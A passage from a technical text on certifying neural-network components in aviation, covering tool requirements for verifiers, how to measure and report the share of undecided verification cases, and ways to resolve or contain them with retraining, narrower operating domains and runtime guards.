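final subproblems, and the tool must have closed every one of them. In the two-ReLU example, the property $y \le 0.6$ needed one split into two, so the tool should have two closed subproblems. If a crash lost one, the count would be 1 and the verdict "undecided". The count doesn't check that each individual proof is correct, which is a matter of soundness, but it costs almost nothing.

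When the verdict is "violated", the tool has to run the network again on the counterexample. In the 2026 competition, some tools' counterexample files omitted the network's outputs or stated them incorrectly, so the organisers ignored the stated outputs and recomputed them from the inputs. They specified the exact version of the reference program (ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, run on a CPU), and the tool operational requirements should do the same.

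Agate, an early-stage verifier in that competition, is an example of what happens without this check. A late bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples made them invalid. The organisers counted 955 incorrect or missing counterexamples, and Agate finished last with a score of 0. If the tool had replayed each counterexample before reporting it, it would have reported the invalid ones as "undecided, counterexample failed replay". A TOR should never let the tool report "holds" in such a case, because the tool may well have been right that the property was violated.

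Replaying the counterexample also settles disagreements when one verifier reports a proof and another reports a violation. *DelBugV* (2023), on finding faults in verifiers, uses this check to decide which tool is wrong. If the counterexample breaks the property, the tool that reported a proof is wrong; otherwise, the tool that reported a violation is. An undecided verdict contradicts neither answer, so comparing tools doesn't reveal when a tool wrongly returns one.

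To meet this requirement, an applicant using MATLAB would have to call two functions. The one described above returns "violated" but not the input that causes the violation, and MathWorks has a separate function for finding adversarial examples.

The fourth requirement covers all remaining cases, and the verifier can't meet it alone. If a computer runs out of memory, the operating system may kill the verifier before it can report anything. A separate supervising program should therefore write "undecided, not finished" for every instance before the verifier starts. It should replace that entry only after receiving a complete result with a matching run number and a checksum confirming that the file is intact. The entry then stays undecided if the verifier crashes, or if the result file is missing or left over from an earlier run.

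The list of causes should at least separate those that call for different responses: loose bounds, time, memory, an unsupported operation, a numerical problem and a crash. It also needs "cause not known", so that nobody has to guess. The ny documentation comes close, because each "unknown" has a reason such as a timeout, an unsupported operator or an exhausted budget of subproblems. The tool can often refuse unsupported operations in advance. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the new version of the property format, includes a standard way for other programs to query what a verifier supports. A verifier can report, for example, that it accepts only properties of a single network.

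Each result should contain the settings that the verifier actually used, which may differ from the ones its developers published. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* lists 17 settings from the verifier's developers for checking a single ACAS Xu property. One of them must be changed from "max" to "min" in MATLAB, because the MATLAB example multiplies the network's output by −1. An engineer who copied the developers' file without that change would run the verifier with the wrong setting. The example also rescales the network before exporting it, because the developers chose their settings for a differently scaled version. The result should therefore also identify the exact network file that the verifier read, for instance by its checksum.

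Whether a proof is sound can depend on the tool's settings. According to Lemesle and colleagues, PyRAT has a safe mode that protects against rounding errors by rounding every operation in the pessimistic direction. This mode works on a CPU but not on a GPU, and users can turn it off for speed. PyRAT reports a proof as "True" whether or not the mode was on. An applicant who needs floating-point soundness therefore has to require the safe mode in the TOR and check that it was on for every result.

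The sixth requirement is that the tool preserve what an undecided run has already established, such as the proof of $y \le 0.5$ from the interrupted run on $y \le 0.45$. Current tools can supply some of this information. Li and colleagues describe a separate command in α,β-CROWN that returns guaranteed upper and lower bounds, and PyRAT's list of unsettled regions is the list of open subproblems. For classifiers, MathWorks' software can report a verdict for each competing class. If it proves a picture of a 3 safe from confusion with every other digit except 8, the engineers have one comparison left to resolve instead of nine.

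### As many verdicts out as instances in

Missing instances need their own requirement because they are usually the hard ones. Suppose the verifier runs the applicant's 1,000 properties in batches, and one batch runs out of memory and loses 10 undecided properties. The output then contains 940 proofs, 10 refutations and 40 undecided verdicts. Every line is correct, but the undecided share of the listed properties has fallen from 5% to 4%.

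The competition report by Ladner and colleagues leaves a tool out of a benchmark's results if the tool timed out on every instance, so a reader can't tell it from one that never entered the benchmark. That is reasonable in a ranking, where both score zero, but in a certification file the same omission would remove the properties that most need attention.

Matching verdicts to properties by identifier avoids the errors that can come from comparing totals or matching by position. Totals can agree even when an instance is missing, if another is duplicated. The MATLAB function returns its verdicts in the order of the input regions, so if a script drops one region, matching by position assigns every later verdict to the wrong property.

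A property can consist of several regions. The ACAS Xu property in the MathWorks example has two, and the function returns a verdict for each. The TOR needs a rule for combining these verdicts: the property holds if it holds in every region, is violated if it is violated in any region, and is otherwise undecided. A script that kept only the first verdict could report the whole property as proved when it had been proved only in the first region.

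### Limits in seconds and limits in steps

A time limit is easy to understand and fits a project schedule, but it makes verdicts depend on the computer. Suppose a proof requires 110,000 subproblems and the computer handles 1,000 per second. The proof takes 110 seconds, just under the 116 seconds that the competition allows for ACAS Xu. A computer that is 10% slower needs 122 seconds and reports a timeout. The original computer might also time out if another program is using it.

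It also matters whether the time limit includes startup. Startup times measured at the 2026 competition ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, and the organisers adjusted the limits to compensate. Without that adjustment, the slowest tool would have used more than half of a 20-second limit just to start.

A step limit, such as "at most 120,000 subproblems", avoids these problems. Both computers in the example would find the proof, one a little later than the other. A step limit also makes memory use more predictable by capping the length of the list of open subproblems, since each two-way split adds only one.

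Step limits don't guarantee identical runs, though, because some verifiers use elapsed time to decide how to search. With the settings in the ACAS Xu example, α,β-CROWN switches to a more precise bounding method and a different way of choosing splits after 20 seconds without a proof, and starts looking for counterexamples after 80 seconds. A slower computer gets through fewer subproblems before the switch, so from then on its search differs from a faster computer's.

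Randomness and rounding have similar effects. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions* has a setting for the random seed and another for deterministic algorithms, which are slower but more reproducible and are off by default. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which can change the last digits of a bound. Usually this makes no difference, but if it changes which ReLU the verifier splits first, the rest of the search may change.

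In practice, each run should have both a step limit and a much longer time limit. The step limit should normally end the run, with a fixed seed, deterministic algorithms and no switches that depend on the clock. The time limit is there to stop runs that hang. The result should record which limit ended the run, because someone else can expect to reproduce the verdict only if it was the step limit.

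If the verifier is sound, one run that proves a property is enough, even if ten other runs timed out. Rerunning undecided instances is therefore legitimate, although repeating a failed statistical test until it passes is not. If the verifier is not perfectly sound, however, each rerun adds a chance of a false proof. Suppose a rare software fault makes the verifier report "holds" in one of every 10,000 runs on a false property, and that all 50 undecided properties are false. Running each once gives about a 0.5% chance of at least one false proof, and running each 20 times raises it to about 9.5%. The tool should keep a record of every run, and the applicant should investigate any property that took many attempts to prove under unchanged settings.

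### Why the TOR should not promise completeness

Even a proof that the tool's method is complete does not justify requiring the tool to decide every instance, because such a proof assumes unlimited time. Lemesle and colleagues state that PyRAT always reaches an answer on ReLU networks "provided an infinite timeout", which no test can check. With any finite limit, the first timeout would put the tool in breach of its TOR, and the applicant would have to explain a failure that everybody expected.

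Rounding can leave a true property undecided even with unlimited time. In the two-ReLU network, $y \le 0.5$ holds with no margin. A verifier that rounds every operation pessimistically to keep its proofs sound may compute an upper bound of 0.5000001 and never prove the property, however often it splits.

The TOR can require the tool to return one of the three verdicts for every instance, within the stated limits plus a small allowance for shutting down. Testers can check this, and the user's procedures depend on it.

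A worthless program could still satisfy all seven requirements. It could return "undecided" for every instance, give "loose bounds" as the cause, and export the entire input region as the only open subproblem, with infinity as the best bound. It would never report a false proof or an invalid counterexample, and it would lose no instances.

This program would fail validation, a separate check in DO-330. Cofer describes verification as checking whether the tool complies with its TOR, and validation as checking whether it meets the user's needs. The applicant needs proofs, and this program never produces any. Real tools decide some cases but not all, and the share depends on the question. The MATLAB function decided only 38 of 500 images when each pixel could change by 0.1. In another MathWorks example, with a change of 0.01, tuned slopes and a different random selection of images, it decided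 495 of 500.

### Should the TOR set a minimum decision rate?

One way to make validation concrete is to require the tool to decide at least, say, 90% of a reference set. This expresses the user's needs as a number, and it would catch an update that weakens the verifier, as happened with the C-code verifier ESBMC. But the applicant could meet a single percentage by choosing easy instances, and the target puts pressure on developers to report "holds" more readily. A single percentage can also hide changes. If an update loses ten old proofs and gains ten new ones, the rate stays the same, although ten properties in the certification file may no longer have a reproducible proof.

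A list of named instances works better. The TOR would require the tool to decide these 180 instances, with these settings, and to give the expected answers. Any failure can then be traced to a specific instance. The instances should resemble the applicant's own, for example properties of an earlier version of the same network, because results on other benchmarks are weak evidence of how the tool will perform on the applicant's instances.

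The list also needs false properties, because only these can expose a tool that wrongly claims a proof. Two of the competition's benchmarks include them. SAT ReLU, the set of logic puzzles with known answers, has both true and false properties, with 2 to 100 variables. SoundnessBench has planted counterexamples. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every property in its 2025 competition version was false, so any claim of a proof probably pointed to a bug. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes the original benchmark, which had 206 such instances and exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou. Its developers warn that new search methods may find the hidden counterexamples more easily, so the set needs regular checking.

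One false proof should stop the applicant from using the tool until someone has found the cause. If the tool fails to decide an instance that it used to decide, its other proofs are still valid, and the applicant only needs to find out why it failed and whether the planned work is still feasible. It therefore seems better to keep the list of expected decisions in the validation criteria, separate from the requirements that protect against false proofs.

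### Test cases

Under TQL-5 the tool is a black box, so the tests can't depend on its source code. Testers can still check all seven requirements, because they can limit the tool's memory, kill its process or damage its files from outside. The two-ReLU network is useful for these tests because its true maximum, 0.5, is known.

| Requirement | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Three verdicts only | Replace the verifier with a dummy that prints "probably safe" | "undecided", unrecognized output |
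| "Holds" only with full coverage | Check $y \le 0.6$ using tuned slopes, first with no splits allowed, then with enough splits | "undecided", then "holds" |
| "Violated" only with a replayed input | Check $y \le 0.45$, then change the saved counterexample to $x = 0.2$ before the replay | "undecided", failed replay |
| Abnormal endings: time | Set a limit far too short for a hard instance | "undecided", time |
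| Abnormal endings: memory | Cap memory so that the operating system kills the verifier | "undecided", memory or cause not known |
| Abnormal endings: unsupported layer | Submit a network with an operation outside the declared list | "undecided", unsupported operation |
| Abnormal endings: damaged output | Cut the result file in half, or leave an old "holds" file in place and crash the verifier | "undecided", incomplete or missing result |
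| Settings recorded | Run one instance twice with a single setting changed | The two records differ in that setting |
| Bounds and open subproblems exported | Stop a run on $y \le 0.45$ after the split on $a$, with the counterexample search off | A bound of 0.5, and the half where $x \ge 0$ still open |
| One verdict per instance | Submit 100 instances and kill one worker process midway | 100 verdicts with 100 different identifiers |

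Interrupted searches need repeated tests, because the fault may appear only if the interruption comes at a particular moment. A tester can kill the verifier at random times over many runs. The properties tested must be false so that any "holds" verdict is an error, since a "holds" for a true property might come from a proof that finished before the interruption. They must also be hard to refute, or the tool will find a counterexample before it is interrupted, so instances from SoundnessBench are suitable.

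If 1,000 runs interrupted at random times produce no false proof, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such interruptions would cause one, since $0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$. This is weak evidence if the final campaign will have thousands of interrupted runs. The count of closed subproblems and the supervisor's initial entry of "undecided, not finished" protect against the fault directly, and the tester can check each by deliberately removing a subproblem or a result file.

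## Measuring the undecided share

Once every instance has exactly one verdict, an applicant can calculate the undecided share. This is usually a percentage of properties, test points, input volume or operating probability, and the same verdicts can give very different percentages depending on which of these the applicant uses.

### One undecided property, four percentages

Suppose a network's only input is the distance to an intruder, from 0.1 to 100 km. The applicant divides this range into 20 stretches of unequal length and writes one property for each. The verifier proves 19 and leaves one undecided, so 5% of the properties are undecided. The applicant also has a model of how often each distance occurs in service and a set of 1,000 test points. Many of these points are at short range because the engineers tested most where the danger is greatest. The table compares two cases that differ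 only in which stretch is undecided.

| Unit | Undecided: 0.1 to 0.5 km | Undecided: 50 to 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| Properties | 5% | 5% |
| Test points | 30% | 2% |
| Input volume | 0.4% | 50% |
| Operating probability | 0.001% | 90% |

In the first case, the applicant could truthfully report any figure from 0.001% to 30%.

The undecided share of properties depends on how the applicant divided up the requirements, and the undecided share of test points depends on how the engineers collected the points. Proofs at 95% of the test points may also cover almost none of the input space, because each local proof covers only a small neighbourhood.

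Volume depends on how the inputs are scaled, so it is less objective than it seems. If the network received the logarithm of the distance, distances from 0.1 to 0.5 km would make up 23% of the input range instead of 0.4%.

Measuring the undecided share by operating probability comes closest to what an authority cares about, but the result depends on the accuracy of the encounter model and ignores severity. Distances under 0.5 km are very rare, yet the aircraft carries a collision-avoidance system for those situations. An applicant who reports an undecided share of 0.001% should therefore also state which inputs are undecided.

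### Robust accuracy as an interval

For image classifiers, the usual unit is the test point. Suppose a verifier has checked local robustness at $n$ test points. Let $C$ be the number that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, and $U$ the number that the network classifies correctly but the verifier leaves undecided. The network misclassifies the remaining points, or the verifier has found a counterexample for them, so none of them is robust. Every point in $C$ is robust, and some unknown number in $U$ are. If $R$ is the true number of robust points, then

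$$\frac{C}{n} \;\le\; \frac{R}{n} \;\le\; \frac{C + U}{n}.$$

The left side is the certified accuracy, and the right side adds the undecided share. Two of the networks in Kaulen's certified-training experiment give very different intervals:

| Network | Certified | Timeouts | True robust accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |

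These upper limits assume that all the timeouts were on correctly classified images. This is likely if the property requires the correct label, because a misclassified image is its own counterexample and the tool should find it at once. If some timeouts were on misclassified images, the limits would still be valid but higher than necessary.

The interval has no most likely value. The midpoint of the first interval, 67.4%, would be a good estimate only if about half of the undecided images were robust, and nothing supports that assumption. Leaving the undecided images out of the total gives $60.28 / 85.67 = 70.4\%$, which is correct only if undecided images are robust as often as decided ones, and that assumption is also unsupported.

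The comparison with the standard CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 is unsettled because that network's interval, 66.04% to 72.62%, lies entirely inside the wide network's.

A network can have a narrow interval and still fail at many test points. In *Robustness Verification*, Ducoffe (2024) describes an Airbus research network that predicts stresses in an aircraft from the loads on it. The team tested whether its outputs stayed within set limits when the inputs changed by up to 5%. They first searched for counterexamples, then applied CROWN, and gave the remaining points to an exact solver. Few of the 1,000 test points were still undecided before the solver ran, but about 45% were unstable. Reports of the undecided share therefore need to include the proved and refuted shares.

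### Adding the sampling error

The interval describes only the images in the test set. To make a claim about other images of the same kind, an applicant has to add the sampling error. For the lower limit, the applicant counts every undecided image as a failure. Each image is then either a success or a failure, and the usual 95% margin for a proportion $p$ applies:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

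With 10,000 images, the wide network's lower limit of $p = 0.6028$ has a margin of 0.96 percentage points. Its upper limit, which counts undecided images as successes, has a margin of 0.85 points. These margins widen the network's interval from 60.3–74.6% to 59.3–75.5%. The same calculation widens the 8/255 network's interval from 35.5–36.8% to 34.6–37.8%.

The calculation also shows where more work would help. For the wide network, timeouts account for 14.3 of the interval's 16.1 points, so more images would barely narrow it, and the applicant needs a better verifier or more computing time. For the other network, sampling error accounts for more than half of the interval's width.

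The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is good for 10,000 images but poor for a small test set or a proportion near 0 or 1. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) uses Bernstein's inequality, which holds for any sample size and would give a margin of about 1.4 points here. Both methods require the test points to be independent draws from the distribution that the claim is about, so engineers can't use either to estimate performance in service from images chosen for their difficulty.

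### Dividing the input range into cells

For a network with only a few inputs, the applicant can measure volume directly. The verifier divides the input region into cells and tries to prove that the property either holds everywhere in each cell or fails everywhere in it. If it can prove neither, the cell is undecided, and the verifier splits it and tries again on the smaller cells.

For example, the two-ReLU network violates the property $y \le 0.45$ wherever $x$ is above 0.45, which is 27.5% of the range from $-1$ to 1. A cell is proved if the upper bound on $y$ is at most 0.45, and violated throughout if the lower bound is above 0.45.

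| Cell width | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Range for the violated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% to 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% to 50% |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 25% to 37.5% |
| 0.125 | 68.75% | 25% | 6.25% | 25% to 31.25% |

Two more rounds narrow the bounds to 26.6% and 28.1%. An ordinary verification run would have stopped at the first counterexample and reported the property as violated. The cells also show where the property holds, which is on almost three quarters of the range.

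A verdict for a cell applies to every part of it, so the verifier never needs to return to a settled cell and the undecided volume cannot grow. This holds even when a split loosens a bound, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries* found to be rare in α,β-CROWN.

Once the cells are small, nearly all the undecided ones lie along the boundary between inputs that satisfy the property and inputs that violate it. With $d$ inputs, this boundary is usually a surface with $d - 1$ dimensions. Halving the cells in every direction multiplies the number of cells along the boundary by about $2^{d-1}$ and divides the volume of each by $2^d$, so their total volume halves. Each halving doubles the number of boundary cells with two inputs and multiplies it by 16 with five, so the method is infeasible for images, which have far more inputs.

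### A braking-distance network

Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) used cells to measure how often a network breaks a monotonicity requirement (*Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs*). The network estimates an aircraft's braking distance from 15 inputs, ten of which describe the state of the brakes. The aircraft has four brakes, each in one of five modes from normal to released. The requirement is that the estimated distance should not get shorter when the brakes get worse. Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) think that future regulations may require formal verification of such properties (*Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*).

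The doctoral thesis *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Vidot, 2022) gives the full procedure. Each cell pairs a better brake state with a worse one, with all other inputs the same for both. A solver looks for a pair of inputs in the cell that breaks the requirement. If none exists, the requirement holds throughout the cell. Otherwise, the solver looks for a pair that satisfies the requirement, and if none exists, the requirement fails throughout the cell. If both kinds of pair exist, the cell is mixed, and the next round splits it.

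The lower limit on the violated share counts only the cells where the requirement fails throughout. The upper limit adds the mixed cells.

| Round | Cells in the full partition | Lower limit | Upper limit | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,800 | 0.03% | 11.57% | 11.54% |
| 2 | 259,200 | 0.45% | 4.11% | 3.66% |
| 3 | 6,480,000 | 1.12% | 1.95% | 0.83% |
| 4 | 25,920,000 | 1.29% | 1.72% | 0.43% |
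| 5 | 103,680,000 | 1.39% | 1.61% | 0.22% |

The five rounds took less than ten hours on a laptop. In the last three, only the two continuous inputs were left to divide. Rounds 4 and 5 each quadrupled the number of cells, as halving both inputs would. The unsettled share fell by about half each time, in line with the boundary argument, while the number of unsettled cells roughly doubled, from about 54,000 to 111,000 and then 228,000.

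The 0.22% differs from a timeout because the solver has answered both questions about every mixed cell, and only the proportion of the cell that breaks the requirement remains unknown. Vidot lists "timeout" among the solver's possible answers, but the printed algorithm checks only whether the solver found a pair. Taken literally, it would count a cell as satisfying the requirement if the search for a violation timed out, which would invalidate the upper limit. The network has only 59 hidden neurons, so this may never have happened, but anyone who reuses the procedure should count such cells as unsettled.

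The result of 1.39% to 1.61% is a share of scenarios. The share of actual landings could be far higher or lower, because the procedure gives every cell the same weight. A comparison between two badly damaged sets of brakes counts as much as one that starts from normal brakes.

### Collision avoidance over a whole encounter

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) applies cells to whole ACAS Xu encounters instead of single advisories. The intruder starts somewhere on a circle with a radius of about 8,000 feet and flies straight at constant speed, while the networks steer the other aircraft. The analysis bounds every position the two aircraft could reach and checks whether any is unsafe.

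The analysis starts with 629 arcs of the circle and 316 ranges of heading, which makes 198,764 cells. If it cannot prove a cell safe, it splits the cell into eight, and it does this at most twice. With $n_d$ the number of cells proved safe after $d$ splits, the proved share is

$$\frac{1}{198{,}764}\left(n_0 + \frac{n_1}{8} + \frac{n_2}{64}\right).$$

Suppose a cell is split into eight pieces and five are proved safe. The other three are each split into eight smaller pieces, and 20 of those 24 are proved safe. The original cell then counts as $5/8 + 20/64 = 0.94$ of a proved cell. Each piece is weighted by its share of the original cell, so splitting a cell doesn't increase its total weight.

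After about 12 days of computing, the proved share was 90.3%. The analysis did not search for counterexamples, so the remaining 9.7% may or may not contain real collisions.

The proved share also varied widely around the average, depending on the intruder's direction. It was about 75% when the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right, and 85% to 100% elsewhere. If most intruders in service came from ahead on the left or right, the undecided share weighted by operating probability would be closer to 25% than to 9.7%.

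Both aircraft also have fixed initial speeds. The result therefore covers only one pair of speeds, which has zero volume in the space of all possible speeds. The applicant would need to use cells that span a range of speeds, or argue that this pair is the worst case.

### Counting the unsafe volume

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) calls the violated share the violation rate and defines computing it as a separate problem. The exact algorithm uses an ordinary verifier and halves any piece of the region that contains both safe and unsafe inputs, until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Adding up the unsafe pieces gives the rate.

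In the two-ReLU example this would never finish, because repeated halving never lands exactly on 0.45. A practical version sets a smallest cell size and treats any cell still mixed at that size as undecided. Even then, the exact count is usually infeasible to compute for larger networks. The problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

Researchers have therefore been looking for approximations. Marzari's 2026 thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, covers approximate counting, faster counting with bound propagation and parallel computing, and the related task of listing the safe regions instead of only measuring them. Some of these methods guarantee their results only with a stated probability, so the applicant should report those results separately from the proofs, as with conformal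 prediction.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* also treats the violation rate as the probability of violating the property. This is correct only if every input in the region is equally likely, which is rarely true of aircraft encounters. Ducoffe adds that when the distribution is uniform, the result depends on which region the engineers chose, and that authorities require this region to be larger than the real operating domain. In the distance example, extending the range from 100 to 200 km and proving the property in the added part would cut the undecided volume from 0.4% to 0.2%, but the short-range results would not change. The applicant should fix the domain's boundaries before the first run and report the undecided share separately for the parts that matter most.

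### Misleading percentages and how to prevent them

An applicant can also report a misleading undecided share even if every verdict is correct. The table shows four ways this can happen, using a list of 1,000 properties with 50 undecided.

| Practice | Reported share | Share under the rule | Reporting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop 30 of the undecided properties | 20 of 970 (2.1%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | Freeze the list before the first run, and keep removed properties in the total |
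| Divide each property into 81 easier ones, of which 50 in all stay undecided | 50 of 81,000 (0.06%) | Up to 50 of 1,000 (5%) | Count a property as proved only when every piece has a proof |
| Raise the time limit until 30 more are proved, and report only the final result | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 5% at the planned limit, 2% after further runs | Set the limit in advance, and report later runs separately with their computing time |
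| Leave out 100 further properties that the tool can't process | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 150 of 1,100 (13.6%) | Count unsupported cases as undecided |

An applicant may have good reason to remove a property. One of the original ACAS Xu properties turned out to be too strict, and an applicant who finds a similar error should be free to correct it. But the reason has to come from the requirement, because a timeout doesn't show whether the property was needed. The applicant can report the undecided share for the corrected list as long as the original share and the reason for each removal appear beside it.

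Dividing a property is also a legitimate way to prove it, and branch and bound does so automatically. The factor of 81 in the table comes from the Airbus stress network, which has 81 outputs. An engineer could treat each test point as one property or as 81. If a single output is undecided at every point, the undecided share is 100% by the first count and 1.2% by the second, although the verifier has not proved the whole output stable at any point. Cells can be weighted by volume, as in the formula for ACAS Xu. Properties have no such natural weights, so the safest rule is to count the original property as undecided until the verifier proves every piece or finds a counterexample to one.

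The applicant should keep any proofs obtained by raising the time limit. But the final undecided share alone is misleading for comparing networks or planning the next verification campaign, because it does not show how much computing time was needed to reach it. Ducoffe gives figures for three networks checked on 304,000 cells of the ACAS Xu input space.

| Network | Not proved by the fast method | Time, fast method | Time, complete method |
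|---|---|---|---|
| "reluplex" | 26% | 15 minutes | 198 hours |
| "corners" | 16% | 8 minutes | 9 hours |
| "adversarial" | 30% | 7 minutes | 4 hours 20 minutes |

The "adversarial" network had the largest undecided share after the fast method but needed the least time with the complete method. It would look like the hardest of the three to verify with a limit of a few minutes, but the easiest with a limit of five hours. An applicant who compares networks should therefore report the undecided share at several time limits, all chosen before the first run.

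## Resolving or containing undecided cases

An applicant who still has 50 undecided properties can try to decide them with more computing, another tool or a retrained network. They can instead contain them by keeping the network out of the undecided region or giving control to something else there. More computing time is the easiest option to try.

### Longer runs and finer splits

Rerunning the verifier for an hour on each of the 50 properties takes about two days on one machine, which is a short time in an aircraft programme. A rerun is most worth trying where the number of open subproblems was already falling when the first run timed out.

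The gap between the limit and the highest output found also affects how hard a case is to resolve. Suppose the limit is 0.6 and a search for counterexamples has found an input that produces 0.59. Any proof then needs an upper bound less than 0.01 above the true maximum, which usually takes many splits. If the search never got above 0.3, a much looser bound may be enough.

When a property is false in part of its region, finer splitting can shrink the undecided strip along the boundary but not remove it.

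### Passing on the open subproblems

A second tool can start where the first one stopped. *Conditional Model Checking* (2011) proposed this for ordinary programs. When a conventional model checker stops without a verdict, it reports only a failure, so the user doesn't learn how much of the program it had verified. A conditional model checker instead reports a condition under which the program meets its specification. Another tool, or the same tool with different settings, then checks the cases the condition doesn't cover. In experiments, running tools in sequence this way solved more problems.

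For the two-ReLU network, the interrupted run on $y \le 0.45$ would report "holds if $x \le 0$", and the second tool would receive only the half of the input range from 0 to 1.

Many tools can't read such a condition. *Verification Artifacts in Cooperative Verification* (2019) describes a program called a reducer, which strips out as much of the verified behaviour as it can and leaves an ordinary program that any verifier can take. With networks, the equivalent step is easy if the first tool split on inputs, because the applicant can write each open cell as a new property. If the tool split on ReLUs, there is an extra step, in which the applicant can connect the value entering each split ReLU to an extra output of the network. "This ReLU is off" then becomes "this output is at most 0", which a verifier can handle like any other output condition.

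The combined proof depends on both tools. If the first wrongly reported the half where $x \le 0$ as verified, the second would never check it. The applicant therefore has to establish the soundness of every tool in the chain and check that the pieces together cover the original region.

Engineers can also aim tests at the open subproblems. In the earlier distance example, the undecided stretch from 0.1 to 0.5 km makes up 0.4% of the range, so 1,000 evenly spread tests would put about four in it. Placing all 1,000 there makes testing of that stretch 250 times denser, though how much certification credit the tests justify is a statistical question.

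### Retraining the network so that proofs are easier

Whether a verifier can prove a property depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute. For the two-ReLU network, interval bounds put the maximum of $y$ at 1.0, twice the true value. But a different network computes exactly the same $y$ for every $x$:

$$y = 0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)\bigr).$$

Here the inner ReLU's output lies in $[0, 1]$, so the outer ReLU's input lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The outer ReLU's output then lies in $[0, 0.5]$, and so does $y$. The crudest method now finds the exact maximum of $0.5$ and proves $y \le 0.6$ without splitting.

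Certified training is designed to produce weights of this kind. While ordinary training reduces the network's error on examples, certified training also computes bounds over a small region around each example and reduces the worst error those bounds allow. The bounds therefore tighten as the network learns.

In practice this lowers accuracy. The classifiers in Kaulen's experiment came from certified training. The standard CIFAR-10 network trained for changes of 8/255 had far fewer timeouts than its counterpart for 2/255, and its proofs cover larger changes. But its ordinary accuracy was 26 percentage points lower. It was wrong on more than two pictures in five, which few applicants could accept.

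The training method affects this trade-off. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compared several methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. MTL-IBP did better where certified accuracy is high, and CC-IBP did better where ordinary accuracy is high. The same comparison found that tuning on the test set had substantially inflated the results in earlier publications. An applicant should therefore expect to lose more accuracy than those publications suggest.

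Newer methods train the network to imitate a second network, the teacher, as in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports gains comparable to those of the best earlier advances, with noticeably longer training or verification times.

Training against counterexamples takes less computation but may not help the verifier. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a small network to find the centre of a toy road in a camera picture 112 pixels wide. They trained it once normally and once with an added penalty for breaking a robustness requirement, using the worst inputs that a gradient search could find. The second network satisfied the requirement far more often in tests, but the verifier's bounds on its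 output were no tighter. When each pixel could change by 0.001, the verifier NNV could only place the horizontal centre between 9 and 107 for the first network and between 8 and 107 for the second. At 0.01, the bounds covered the whole picture for both.

Any retraining invalidates the existing proofs, so an applicant would probably not retrain to resolve a few undecided properties, but might well do so if a third of the properties were undecided.

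### Narrowing the declared operating range

The applicant can keep the network unchanged and make a narrower claim about it. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of the learned component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* describes EASA objectives under which applicants record specific operational limitations and trace the component's parameters to those of the system. These objectives do not require the two domains to be the same size.

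If the applicant shrinks both, the system must not operate in the undecided region. In the distance example, an applicant could perhaps give up 50 to 100 km, where a collision-avoidance system has little to do, but giving up 0.1 to 0.5 km would defeat the purpose of the system.

Industry standards also limit how far the applicant can narrow a product's operating ranges. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* compares the full standard for ACAS Xu with HCAS, a simplified open-source version of its horizontal logic. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second and covers distances only up to 56,000 feet. The standard covers speeds up to 600 knots and requires surveillance of head-on intruders out to about 85,000 feet. A product limited to the HCAS ranges would be easier to verify but would not meet the standard.

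If the applicant shrinks only the component's domain, the aircraft will still enter the undecided region, and something else must detect this and take over.

### Guards at run time

The usual arrangement for containing undecided cases is called Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes its parts as a high-performance learned controller, a monitor, and a simpler controller that engineers have verified. The monitor hands control to the simple controller when relying on the learned one is no longer justified. The simple controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, not do the learned controller's job.

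A verifier's results can determine when a runtime shield is active. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides the input space in advance into a part proved safe and a part that is possibly unsafe. The network acts alone in the safe part, while elsewhere a shield checks each action and overrides any that might be unsafe. The shield covers both undecided and refuted regions, so the applicant no longer needs to tell them apart.

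Other guards check every action and need no neural network verifier. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a monitor that tests each action of a car's network against a formula from a proved model of the car, and substitutes a fallback action if the test fails. With such a guard, a network could be safe even if a verifier left every case undecided. But the paper notes that some applications have no obvious fallback, and that verifying the network beforehand is better for those.

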